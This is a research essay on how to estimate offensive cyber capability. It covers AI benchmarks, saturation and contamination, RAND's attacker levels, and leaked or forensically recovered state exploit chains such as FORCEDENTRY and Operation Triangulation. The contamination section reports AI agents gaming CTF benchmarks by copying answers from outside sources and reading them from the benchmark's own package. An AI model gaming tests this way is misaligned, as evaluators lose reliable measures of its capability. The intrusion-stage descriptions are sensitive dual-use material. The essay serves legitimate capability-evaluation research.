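# Measuring offensive cyber capabilities beyond publicly available tools

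## What public tools and benchmarks measure, and what they leave out

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to break into someone else's computer systems, whether to steal, spy or cause damage. States use it for espionage and war, criminal groups for money, and security firms to test their clients' defences. AI developers and governments now also measure it in AI models, since a model that can write software can to some degree attack it. Most public discussion relies on hacking tools that anyone can download and on published test scores, which show only part of what exists. State services keep their best tools secret, and AI laboratories may have models they have not released. It is still unclear how much is hidden and how an outsider could estimate it.

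A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that someone can use to break its security. An exploit is a working method or program that an attacker uses to gain something from a vulnerability. A person or a model can be good at finding vulnerabilities but poor at building exploits. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the product's maker, so no fix exists. An N-day is a vulnerability that has already been disclosed, but attackers can still use it against any system whose owner has not installed the patch. Modern products have several layers of defence, so attackers often need an exploit chain, which is a series of exploits that each get past one layer.

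### An intrusion from first access to goal

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical intrusion of the kind professional testers rehearse. The attacker explores a company's public website and comes across a page the company never meant outsiders to find. A flaw in that page lets the attacker run commands on the web server, which provides a foothold with limited rights on one machine. The attacker then gains administrator rights (privilege escalation), gets past the antivirus software, and uses the server to reach other machines inside the network (lateral movement), including an application server and a database. By the end, the attacker controls the whole cluster.

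Only some of these steps require an exploit. Others require searching, reusing passwords found on compromised machines, and avoiding detection, which are harder to score.

### Tools and tests in public view

Public tools include scanners, which search networks and websites for known weaknesses, and published exploits, which researchers often release once a flaw is known. Penetration-testing frameworks such as Metasploit, designed for break-ins that a system's owner has authorised, package exploits for reuse. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that older automated tools like these exploit only known vulnerabilities, using rules that a programmer wrote beforehand. They are therefore a fair measure only of what almost anyone can do to a badly maintained system.

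Public tools can be powerful, though. *Commodification of Cyber Capabilities* (2019) already described a "grand cyber arms bazaar" in which commercial, criminal and open sources all supplied sophisticated capabilities. The paper still ranked established actors, who had the most advanced and accurate tools, above emerging and opportunistic ones.

Public AI benchmarks come in a few forms. The oldest and most common is the capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a self-contained security puzzle that the player solves by recovering a hidden string. Cybench, which many AI developers cite, consists of 40 such tasks from four competitions. Other benchmarks require a model to reproduce known flaws in real software. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks of this kind, and at its standard level the model receives the unpatched source code and some context about the faulty component. Another form is the cyber range, a simulated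 network in which an attacker, human or AI, must complete a whole operation. Liu and colleagues built an open range with 110 vulnerabilities in 15 web applications, which sit in front of eight networks containing 156 internal machines. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has used two ranges of its own. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes one as a 32-step attack on a corporate network and the other as a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

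Public benchmarks cover only some of the skills an attacker uses. *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, a taxonomy by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI laboratories, includes reconnaissance, building malicious software, deceiving staff, avoiding detection, and hiding one's identity after discovery. It also has a separate category for rare advantages, such as access to a software maker's internal code. A CTF task mainly tests finding and exploiting flaws, and it has no defenders to evade. When Zhuo and colleagues surveyed the widely used benchmarks in February 2026, they found none that covered exploit chaining, or command and control, the channel through which an attacker directs compromised machines.

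The tests also have a gap in the kinds of attackers they cover. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, observes that its members' risk thresholds mostly concern help to people with little skill, and generally do not discuss highly skilled, well-resourced attackers. Microsoft's highest threshold, which mentions a "well-resourced and expert actor", is an exception. A developer can therefore test carefully against its own threshold and still learn little about what a state service would do with the model.

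### What a well-resourced actor has

A well-resourced actor is an attacker with specialist staff, money, time, private tools and infrastructure, such as a state service or a leading criminal group. The American research organisation RAND roughly quantified these resources in its 2024 report on the theft of trained AI models, *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defines five levels of operational capacity (OC). A companion study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the levels.

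| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Infrastructure and access at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for insiders, access instead |
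| OC4: standard operations by leading institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state resources such as legal cover and interception |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades |

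The levels describe operations, and one institution can work at several of them. RAND estimates that the most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. OC5 covers only their handful of highest-priority operations. The criminal groups at OC3 are the least capable actors that count as well-resourced in the sense used above.

RAND argues against the common practice of judging an attack's feasibility by the price of buying or developing the capability it needs, such as a way into a web browser, because a state has usually paid for the capability already and can use it many times. One more attack therefore costs the state far less than the full price. Of the 38 attack methods RAND considered, eight were likely infeasible up to OC3 and likely feasible at OC4 or OC5.

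The evidence that the top level is years ahead of public knowledge comes partly from history and partly from interviews. RAND collected many examples of states developing new kinds of attack years or decades before others discovered them. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed also reported that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders cannot check that claim, and RAND's experts agreed with one another much less about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower levels. Still, their reports give a reason to expect that counts of detected attacks will be too low, especially for the most capable attackers.

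### From a score to an attacker

If a model solves 30% of the tasks in a public benchmark, we can conclude very little about an attacker who uses AI until we compare the model, agent scaffold, budget, safeguards and human help in the test with those in the attack.

Published benchmark results may not cover the model in question, because they go out of date quickly. In February 2026, Zhuo and colleagues reported a best result of 28.9% on CyberGym. By April, Anthropic was reporting 83% for Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from general release. Results under a single model name can also come from different versions. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* attributes part of a public disagreement about Mythos Preview to some evaluators having tested an early internal version, which was much weaker than the one selected partners received.

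An agent scaffold is the software around an AI model that gives it tools, memory and a loop to work in. Building one is part of elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, training and repeated attempts. Developers have no standard method of elicitation, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that this makes their results hard to compare. An attacker with good engineers can build a scaffold for a single purpose, which can make the same model much more capable.

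Budget here mainly means the token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt, which is a measure of computation. UK AISI found that performance on its ranges rose with the logarithm of computation, so each doubling of the budget brought roughly the same further progress. Performance was still rising at the largest budget tested, so a score at one fixed budget doesn't show the most a model can achieve.

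Safeguards are the refusals and misuse filters that developers build into public models. A safeguards-off test disables them, which comes closer to the position of an attacker who has stolen or trained a model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card covers one new model in two configurations. Fable 5, for general use, blocks work in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity, while Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. Filters may not account for the whole difference between a public model and a restricted one. SecurityWeek reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5, a public model, came close to Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but remained well behind at turning them into exploits. Anthropic explained that it had avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive cyber tasks, in which case disabling the filters would not close the gap.

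Human help is the hardest of the five to quantify. Liu and colleagues measured a rough proxy for it by running six AI systems first with only a starting address, then with hints a reconnaissance team might supply, such as which pages are vulnerable and how. With the hints, the best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the company's Codex scaffold, improved from 16.1% to 33.0% on attacks against web applications and from 31.7% to 46.3% on attacks inside the networks. The hints were accurate, so the test doesn't account for the mistakes a real reconnaissance team sometimes makes.

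### Why failures prove so little

A success in a fair test gives a lower bound on a model's capability, and anyone who can reproduce the test conditions can expect the model to succeed again at some rate. A failure is weaker evidence about capability, because a few attempts can easily miss a low success rate. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 1%, a tester who allows three attempts has about a 3% chance of seeing a success, and will most likely report that the model cannot do the task. An attacker who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Even ten failures with no successes rule out only values of *p* above about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence.

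Treating repeated attempts as independent tends to overstate the chance that one will succeed. If the model lacks a necessary idea, every attempt fails for the same reason. On a monitored network, an attacker may also get few attempts before being detected, but one who does not care which company is breached can spread the attempts across a thousand of them.

A poor result with one set of AI tools can be out of date within months, so it does not establish a lasting ceiling on capability. In a RAND study, people had eight hours to attempt CTF challenges with the best chatbots of August 2025. They almost never solved the harder challenges, and the help they got from AI was statistically insignificant. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) returned to the same challenges with Claude Code, an agent scaffold for programming, and two Claude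 models available in April 2026. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, with prompts that contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and the whole set cost less than $20. The comparison cannot separate the effects of the model and the scaffold because both changed, and at least one run also benefited from progress that an earlier model had left behind on the target.

A failed test counts as evidence about an attacker to the extent that the tester matched that attacker in all five respects. Many evaluators could match an OC2 operation, which takes $10,000 and a few weeks of one capable person's time. Matching one OC4 operation would take up to $10 million and 100 specialists for a year. We can therefore learn something about weak attackers from failed tests, but rarely much about strong ones.

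### Saturation and contamination

Public benchmarks also saturate at the top of the scale, where a well-resourced actor would sit. Models score so high that the test can no longer tell them apart. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the best results on Cybench rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 3*, an online summary of the card's cyber chapter, both Mythos Preview and the older Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 35 Cybench tasks that Anthropic ran. On CyberGym, a harder test, the same two models scored 83% and 67%, as Huang reports in the newsletter *Agentic AI*, so Cybench no longer showed a difference that CyberGym could still measure. Huang also quotes Anthropic's verdict that Cybench is "no longer sufficiently informative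 of current frontier model capabilities".

A benchmark can saturate below 100%, because some of the remaining tasks may be faulty. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a blog post by the security vendor depthfirst, argues that this is true of CyberGym, so a model that scores 83% may have less than 17 percentage points left to gain. UK AISI had a related statistical problem with its suite of narrow cyber tasks, which it uses to estimate how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete reliably. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time even on the longest tasks, which take about 12 hours, so the results give a lower bound for each model's estimate but barely constrain the upper bound.

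The obvious remedy is harder tests, and by September 2026 Anthropic was reporting results on several newer ones, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. These may soon become too easy as well. On the hard tier of Irregular's private tasks, models scored near zero until mid-2025 but reached roughly 60% by late autumn. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a similar observation from Stanford University's AI Index: "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months."

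Contamination means that the solutions have reached the model, either in its training data or during the test. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) compared scores on an old public set of CTF tasks with scores in live contests that used unpublished tasks. The success rate of older models, such as GPT-4.1, fell from 14.4% on the old set to 6.3% in the live contests. The live tasks may have been harder, so contamination may not explain the whole drop. A second experiment gave stronger evidence. Lee and colleagues gave one agent a web search tool, as a human contestant would have, and its success rate on the old set rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. They found 71 attempts at cheating in the logs, and in 63 of these the agent had copied the answer directly from an outside source. In one case it installed the benchmark's own software package and read the answer there.

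How common this is depends on the set-up. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that models had solved a Cybench task by looking up answers in at least 0.3% of its logs, which is a small share. But CAISI notes that even when a benchmark is newer than the model, the answer can leak during the test. Its own agents once found a Cybench solution in a configuration file that someone had left accessible to them.

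Contamination is a worse problem than saturation for inferring a model's capability. A saturated test still supports a lower bound, though a low one, whereas a contaminated test may not support even that, because the model may have recalled a solution instead of hacking the target. Keeping the tasks private, as Irregular does, protects against contamination but prevents outsiders from checking the tasks or the scoring.

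### When a score overstates

Although public scores may understate a model's capability, they can also overstate how well it would perform against a defended network. A CTF task states the goal clearly and guarantees that a solution exists, a guarantee real attackers don't have. An open-path test removes some of this help by setting a goal without planting a flaw or prescribing a route. Many cyber ranges also have no defenders, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges.

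GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on UK AISI's longest narrow tasks, but without hints it scored 16.1% and 31.7% in the more realistic networks of Liu and colleagues. The systems tested in that study missed hidden pages, gave different results from one run to the next and failed to complete long sequences of steps. They also triggered honeypots, decoy machines that exist only to reveal intruders. Triggering one could end an operation on a live network.

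The objections above also apply to these low figures, because Liu and colleagues ran every system on a fixed budget of steps. Their scoring also left out valid vulnerabilities that the systems found but the researchers had not planned for, including a zero-day in the popular program ComfyUI. A single score can therefore overestimate how well a model would do against defended targets and still underestimate what it could do with more time.

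Sperisen and colleagues conclude that useful tests will need active defenders who can notice an attack and respond. Such tests cost far more to build, and their results depend on how good the defenders are. Defenders may also have their own AI, which a test of offence alone leaves out. Until such tests exist, it is unclear how much to discount benchmark scores, but the discount should probably not be large. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, through at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that expert assessments and cyber benchmarks had already pointed to this kind of capability.

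## State hacking tools exposed by a leak and by forensic work

An evaluator who cannot match a state operation in a test can still study tools that states and their suppliers have used. Sometimes an outsider obtains and publishes these tools, but more often investigators recover them from victims' devices. This evidence is more direct than a benchmark score because the tools worked against real targets at a known date. However, they are a poor sample of what exists, and the main difficulty is estimating how unrepresentative they are.

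### The Shadow Brokers leak

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish hacking tools that it claimed came from the Equation Group, one of the most skilled espionage groups known. Security researchers widely attribute the Equation Group's tools to the US National Security Agency (NSA), according to SC Media's *Chinese APT group used stolen NSA tools prior to Shadow Brokers leak*. *Buckeye*, a May 2019 report by the security company Symantec, says the Shadow Brokers first released samples and offered the full collection to the highest bidder, then published more over the following months. The last large release came in April 2017.

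That release included the Windows exploits EternalBlue, EternalRomance and EternalSynergy. It also included DoublePulsar, a backdoor that let an attacker load more software onto a compromised machine, and FuzzBunch, a framework for managing DoublePulsar and other tools.

The general design was similar to that of Metasploit, which anyone could download and which also packages exploits together with the software that runs after a break-in. The difference was that EternalRomance and EternalSynergy used a Windows vulnerability that Microsoft did not patch until March 2017. Before then, a company could have installed every update and run every public scanner without learning that it was exposed, so no test with public tools would have measured this part of the NSA's capability.

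The available dates give only a minimum for how long the flaw stayed secret. At least one attacker was exploiting it on 31 March 2016, almost a year before the patch, and the Equation Group had probably known of it for longer.

Many attackers rushed to use the tools once they were public. EternalBlue helped spread the WannaCry ransomware in May 2017, a month after the last release. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) puts the damage from WannaCry and from NotPetya, another global attack that used the leaked tools, at billions of dollars each. RAND's argument that a state pays for a capability once and can then reuse it cheaply applies even more strongly to a thief, who pays none of the development cost. The cost of building a tool is therefore a poor guide to who will be able to use it later.

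A leak can reveal tools that no investigator has found in use, along with the software operators used to run them. But the Shadow Brokers could publish only what they had obtained, and outsiders do not know what fraction of the Equation Group's tools that was.

### Buckeye's earlier copy

Symantec's main finding in 2019 was that Buckeye, an espionage group also called APT3, had used a version of these tools before the leak. Buckeye had been active since at least 2009. Researchers have linked it to China's Ministry of State Security, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Used NSA Tool a Year Before Shadow Brokers Leak*. On 31 March 2016, Buckeye used a variant of DoublePulsar against a target in Hong Kong, and an hour later it attacked an educational institution in Belgium. The Shadow Brokers released their first samples more than four months after these attacks, and released DoublePulsar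 itself more than a year after them.

Buckeye installed the backdoor with its own exploit tool, which Symantec calls Bemstour. Bemstour combined two Windows flaws, both zero-days in 2016. One was the flaw behind EternalRomance. The other leaked information about the target's memory that the attack needed, and the Equation Group's tools had used different flaws for that step. Microsoft learned of this second flaw only when Symantec reported it in September 2018, so Buckeye's addition went unreported for about two and a half years of known use, including the period when much of the security industry was studying the leaked tools. In *UPSynergy*, a follow-up for the security company Check Point, Lechtik and Grossman (2019) also thought the group had developed capabilities in-house.

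How Buckeye got hold of DoublePulsar is unclear. Symantec thought the group most likely reconstructed the tools from network traffic it had captured, possibly during an Equation Group attack. It considered a poorly secured Equation Group server or an insider less likely. Symantec was firmer in its press release, reproduced in Scoop's *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers*, calling this the first case it had seen of a group recovering unknown tools used against it and using them on others. The technical report does not quite support that confidence, and CERT-EU, the European Union's computer emergency team, treats the route as unknown in its memo *Gothic Panda possibly used DoublePulsar a year before the Shadow Brokers leak* (2019). Buckeye never used FuzzBunch, which suggests that it had only part of the collection.

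If the traffic explanation is right, the targets of a hidden tool are the first to see it, provided they record their network traffic and have the skill to analyze it. Rival intelligence services are well placed to do this, but the public is not. Symantec published three years after the event, and probably could not have linked the backdoor to the Equation Group without the leaked copy for comparison. Several governments can therefore know about a capability before anyone writes about it publicly.

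The leaked version of DoublePulsar may also have been out of date. Buckeye's variant contained code for newer versions of Windows and an extra layer of disguise, which Symantec thinks the original developers may have written. If they did, the Equation Group already had a better version in March 2016, at least a year before the leak in April 2017.

Bemstour also stayed in use after exposure. Buckeye's usual activity had stopped by the time US prosecutors indicted three alleged members in November 2017, but someone kept using the tool until at least September 2018. Symantec found a copy that Bemstour's developers appear to have built on 23 March 2019, eleven days after Microsoft patched the second flaw.

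### FORCEDENTRY

Forensic work starts from a victim. In March 2021 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examined a Saudi activist's phone and found that it had been infected with Pegasus, spyware that the company NSO Group sells to governments. Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues (2021) report in *FORCEDENTRY* that the group kept a backup of the phone and re-examined it months later. They found 31 files labelled as GIF images that had arrived just before the infection. The files' format matched crashes that Citizen Lab had seen on another hacked phone. Citizen Lab sent the files to Apple on 7 September, and Apple released a patch six days later.

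Marczak and colleagues believe that the exploit had been in use since at least February 2021, about seven months before the patch. The sample was in the backup for most of that time, but even a specialist team with that evidence needed a second look and a second victim to recognise it.

FORCEDENTRY was a zero-click exploit, so the victim did not have to open or tap anything. Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, found that the first stage relied on a single flaw in how Apple's software decoded an old image format. The format has no scripting language, which an attacker would normally want at this point, so NSO's developers used more than 70,000 drawing commands to build a small simulated computer inside the decoder and ran the next step on that.

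The next step had to escape the sandbox, an isolated compartment in which the phone handles incoming files. Beer and Groß (2022) explain in a second post that it used only logic flaws, combining legitimate functions of the operating system in ways their designers had not intended. Apple's defences against memory corruption, on which it had spent heavily, therefore had no effect. The phone then fetched a further stage from the attackers' server, and the analysts could not trace the attack any further.

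So the number of flaws in the chain is unknown. There was one in the image decoder and at least one in the sandbox escape, and the missing stages may have used others. Even in the stages they could read, Beer and Groß found it hard to separate vulnerabilities from abused features.

The researchers judged the builder by the quality of the work. They called the exploit one of the most technically sophisticated they had ever seen, and thought that NSO's capabilities rivalled those "previously thought to be accessible to only a handful of nation states". They did not estimate a cost or a number of staff. The skill in the exploit is also not evidence of the attacker's skill, because NSO's customers buy access as a service. A government with no specialists of its own could attack the activist's phone with a tool of this quality. On RAND's scale, such a customer would perhaps have an OC4 tool, but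 not the 100 specialists who go with that level.

FORCEDENTRY was one of a series of zero-click exploits used by NSO. In 2019 NSO used a flaw in WhatsApp against more than 1,400 phones during a two-week observation period. In 2020 it used another in Apple's iMessage, which to Citizen Lab's knowledge nobody has publicly identified. Apple then added a new protection to iMessage, and Marczak and colleagues suspect that NSO developed FORCEDENTRY to get around it. Two years after Apple patched the flaw behind FORCEDENTRY, Citizen Lab's *BLASTPASS* (2023) reported another zero-click chain delivering Pegasus, found on the phone of an employee of a Washington-based civil society organisation. Google Project Zero's *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (2025) describes many similarities with FORCEDENTRY, including the use of an obscure image compression format.

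Investigators found each chain separately, and each time NSO had, or soon acquired, a replacement. A recovered chain therefore gives a lower bound on what the company could do at the time. Investigators also recovered only the iPhone version. Beer and Groß knew in 2021 that NSO sold similar attacks on Android phones, but they had no sample.

### Operation Triangulation

Kaspersky, a security company based in Moscow, discovered Operation Triangulation, a spyware campaign against iPhones, on its own premises. In early 2023 its network monitoring flagged suspicious traffic from iPhones on the office Wi-Fi. Kaspersky's *How to catch a wild triangle* describes staff collecting their colleagues' devices to investigate. Retrieving the exploit chain took about half a year, partly because the spyware was held only in the phone's memory and its traces disappeared whenever the phone restarted.

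Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023) described the whole attack at a conference that December. The attack used four zero-days and, like FORCEDENTRY, arrived through iMessage without any action by the victim. One component had about 11,000 lines of code, most of it for working with the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system. The attackers had written a second kernel exploit, almost entirely different from the first, for the same two flaws. They also checked the identity of each victim before sending the later stages, and removed the evidence of the break-in afterwards.

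Schneier on Security's *Operation Triangulation* (2023) quotes Kaspersky as saying that the oldest traces of infection dated from 2019 and that the attack was still under way in June 2023. The campaign therefore lasted about four years, but the attackers may not have used the same four zero-days throughout. The code that Kaspersky recovered supported iPhone chips that did not exist in 2019, so the attackers had at least updated it since then, and they may have replaced whole exploits. The number of victims is also uncertain. Schneier on Security's *New iPhone Exploit Uses Four Zero-Days* (2024) quotes a range of "dozens if not thousands" of iPhones.

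Kaspersky had by then reported more than thirty zero-days that attackers were using, and Larin and colleagues called this attack chain "definitely the most sophisticated" they had "ever seen". They suspected the attackers had exceptional resources mainly because the attack used a hardware feature in Apple's chips that Apple's own firmware did not use. The feature let the attackers bypass a protection that would otherwise have held even after they had broken into the kernel. Larin searched firmware, published source code and device files, found no mention of the feature, and could not explain how anyone had learned to use it.

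An analyst's puzzlement over how the attackers knew about the feature is weak evidence that they had inside information. Operating the feature required a checksum that Kaspersky took to be a secret, custom-made algorithm, but within two weeks of the talk the hardware hacker Hector Martin had recognised it as a variant of a standard error-correcting code. Larin himself allowed that Apple might once have revealed the feature by mistake in a software release. The attackers' knowledge is still partly unexplained, though, and theft is another possible source of such knowledge. In 2025 Google saw Chinese espionage operators take intellectual property from technology companies, potentially including source code, which could help them find new flaws.

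Kaspersky did not say who built the tools. The Stack reported that Russian agencies blamed the NSA, but those agencies are an interested party. Kaspersky was confident that it had not been the main target. If it was right, the other victims were less likely to notice the attack, since few of them probably employed a team of malware analysts.

### Coruna and the survival of an exposed tool

Work on the code continued after Kaspersky's disclosure. In February 2025, Google captured parts of an unfamiliar iPhone attack used by a customer of a surveillance company. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) reports that the same kit appeared that summer on compromised Ukrainian websites, where a suspected Russian espionage group was using it. By the end of the year, a criminal group operating from China had put it on many fake financial websites to steal cryptocurrency. Google does not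 know how the kit passed between these users but suspects a market in second-hand exploits.

Google recovered the whole kit from these fake sites, which attacked any iPhone that visited, wherever it was. The Ukrainian sites had delivered the kit only to selected users in one area. The exploits Google collected were disguised, but it then found that the criminals had once installed the debug version, which left the code readable and revealed the internal names the developers used. The kit contained 23 exploits, forming five complete chains, for versions of iOS released between September 2019 and December 2023.

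Two of the exploits targeted flaws that Triangulation had used, but "shared vulnerabilities alone don't prove shared authorship", as Kaspersky's Boris Larin told The Hacker News (2026). Apple had patched those flaws in 2023, and other researchers had written exploits for them from public descriptions. Some of the kit's download links still worked, so Kaspersky could collect the code and compare it with Triangulation's. Kaspersky's *Coruna* concludes that one of the five kernel exploits it examined was an updated version of the Triangulation exploit. The other four shared its code base, and the developers had written two of them after Triangulation became public. Kaspersky (2026) says it is confident that one author produced the kernel exploits in both the kit and Triangulation.

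Coruna is the best evidence so far of what forensic work misses. In 2023 Kaspersky spent half a year examining the phones in its own offices and recovered one chain with four zero-days. The larger Coruna kit shows that the developers had a framework into which they could fit new exploits as old flaws were patched, and that they kept doing so after Kaspersky had thoroughly exposed that chain. Coruna's newest exploits date from around the end of 2023, so when Google first saw the kit in February 2025, it was already about a year behind whatever the developers had by then.

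### Yearly counts of exploited zero-days

Single cases cannot show whether this kind of capability is common, so the usual source is a yearly count. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google tracked 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. The yearly count has stayed between 60 and 100 since 2021.

Google could attribute only some of the 90 to a type of attacker. For the first time, it linked more of them to commercial surveillance vendors like NSO than to traditional state espionage groups. It attributed at least ten to groups linked to China, the most for any state, and nine to financially motivated criminals. A separate Google announcement, *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, describes the first case of an attacker having a zero-day exploit that the company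 believes AI helped to develop.

The count includes only flaws that attackers exploited before a patch was available and that someone then detected and disclosed. All 90 now have patches. Zero-days still being used in secret are excluded, so the count measures discoveries more than capability. If attackers use *N* zero-days in a year and defenders eventually notice a fraction *d* of them, the expected count is *N* × *d*. Nobody has a good independent estimate of *d*, and a count of 90 is equally consistent with 100 zero-days at 90% detection and 900 at 10%.

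Year-to-year changes have the same problem. Google's count of zero-days in mobile operating systems fell from 17 in 2023 to 9 in 2024, then rose to 15 in 2025. Charrier and colleagues attribute part of the rise to researchers recovering more complete chains. A chain of three flaws adds three to the total if investigators find all of it, but only one if they find just the first stage. Browser zero-days fell to under 10% of the total. Google attributes some of the drop to better browser security, but also thinks attackers have become harder to observe. Its attributions to North Korean groups fell from five to none in one year, which could reflect a change in tactics or just in what Google could see.

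Later discoveries can also raise old totals. Google first counted 75 exploited zero-days for 2024, then raised the figure to 78 as older incidents came to light, according to VPNCentral's *Google tracked 90 exploited zero-days in 2025, with enterprise targets rising fast*. That 4% revision may understate how many were missed, because it only covers cases that surfaced within about a year, and Buckeye's second flaw took two and a half years to surface.

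Coruna suggests that many entries could be missing. Google lists 23 exploits in the kit, and 11 of them have no number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities (CVE), so a count based on the catalogue would include just over half of the kit. Google warns that its matching is unfinished. Some of the 11 may be techniques that do not count as separate vulnerabilities, and some may not have been zero-days when attackers first used them.

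### Which operations investigators catch

Detection bias matters all the more because investigators are more likely to catch operations that infect many devices than those that infect few. Suppose, for illustration, that each infected phone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading an investigator to the exploit, independently of the others. An attacker who infects 1,400 phones, as NSO's customers did through WhatsApp, would then have about a 75% chance of exposure, compared with about 2% for an attacker who infects 20. The most restrained users of a capability, who are likely to include the best state services, will therefore hardly appear in the record.

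The choice of victims also affects whether tools are recovered. Marczak and colleagues argue that NSO's tools keep being discovered because its customers use them recklessly, against activists and journalists whom watchdog organisations can help. Triangulation's operators attacked a company that employs many malware analysts, and Coruna's last known users delivered the kit to any iPhone that opened their scam sites. All three recoveries depended on targeting decisions that a more careful attacker would have avoided.

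Some equipment is also hard to inspect. Fourteen of the zero-days in Google's 2025 count affected edge devices, such as routers and security appliances at the boundary of a company's network. Most of these devices cannot run the software that companies use to detect intruders, and Charrier and colleagues say fourteen is probably an undercount. Chinese espionage groups concentrate on these devices.

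The investigator's own position may also affect which attacks are found. Google ranks China first among states, while a Russian company discovered the operation that Russia blames on the United States. Firms see the networks of their customers and staff, so a ranking of states by detected zero-days partly reflects which firms were looking and where.

These biases mostly lead to underestimating careful and well-resourced attackers, but they cannot be used to calculate by how much. Recovered chains also do not show how many unused flaws a state keeps in stock, or how often someone else rediscovers them.

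### Intrusions that need no zero-day

A sceptic could argue that zero-days get too much attention, because most intrusions, including those by states, do not need one. Coruna supports this view. Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026) points out that Apple had patched every flaw in the kit by the time Google saw attackers using it. One exploit that the suspected Russian group used in the summer of 2025 depended on a flaw that Apple had fixed in January 2024. It could work only on phones that had not been updated for about a year and a half, and the group evidently expected to find enough of them. One state-sponsored group has also run intrusions through a publicly available AI tool.

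N-days are also becoming more useful to attackers. Charrier and colleagues find that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its widespread exploitation by several groups is shrinking, and that Chinese espionage groups seem to share exploits faster than they used to. How quickly an ordinary company installs updates is probably a better guide to its risk than recovered zero-day chains are.

The reply is weaker as an argument about capability, however. Using a zero-day risks losing it, so a state has good reason to use an easier way in if there is one. We would therefore see few zero-days in ordinary intrusions whether states had very few or a great many. The difference shows in attacks on targets with no easier way in, where the recovered cases are fairly clear. FORCEDENTRY, for example, worked on fully updated iPhones until Apple patched it.

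The reply also relies on zero-days always being rare and expensive, which is true of iPhone exploit chains but much less true elsewhere. Many of the flaws that attackers exploited in security and networking products in 2025 came from basic errors, such as failing to check user input. A criminal group linked to the CL0P extortion brand exploited at least one flaw in Oracle's business software from August 2025, weeks before a patch existed, and then sent extortion emails to executives at numerous organisations. Such a group is near the bottom of the range of well-resourced attackers.

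## Estimating hidden stocks of zero-day flaws

Outsiders cannot count the zero-days that attackers hold in reserve, but they can estimate how long a flaw stays secret, how often two people find the same one, and what buyers pay for one.

In the United States, these estimates bear on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), in which government agencies decide together whether to keep a flaw secret or report it to the product's maker. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if secret flaws last long enough and others rarely find them, officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to report one.

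### The RAND collection

The best data come from a private collection of 207 exploits that a single group of researchers gathered between 2002 and 2016. Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied it in the RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, which calls the group BUSBY to protect its identity. Some of the group's members had worked for states, and states used many of its products, so Ablon and Bogart treat the collection as a stand-in for a state's arsenal.

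Three analysts examined the exploit code and documentation to find out when BUSBY discovered each flaw and when it had a working exploit. They then searched public sources for signs that anyone else had disclosed the flaw. They counted a flaw as dead even if someone had only described it on a mailing list as an ordinary bug.

By March 2016, outsiders had exposed 75 of the exploits and BUSBY had disclosed eight. Another 66 were still secret and affected current products. Thirteen relied on flaws that would never be patched because the makers no longer updated the products. In 21 cases the makers had removed the flaw while revising their code, apparently without noticing that it was a security problem. The status of the other 24 was uncertain.

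A simple average of the ages at death would be too low, because the longest-lived exploits had not died yet. Ablon and Bogart therefore used survival analysis, which is common in medical studies where some patients are still alive at the end. Their main tool, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, gives the probability that an exploit survives beyond age *t*:

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ)

The product runs over every age up to *t* at which an exploit died. Here *nᵢ* is the number of exploits alive and under observation just before each such age, and *dᵢ* is the number that died at that age. An exploit still secret when the study ended counts towards *nᵢ* only up to the age it had reached.

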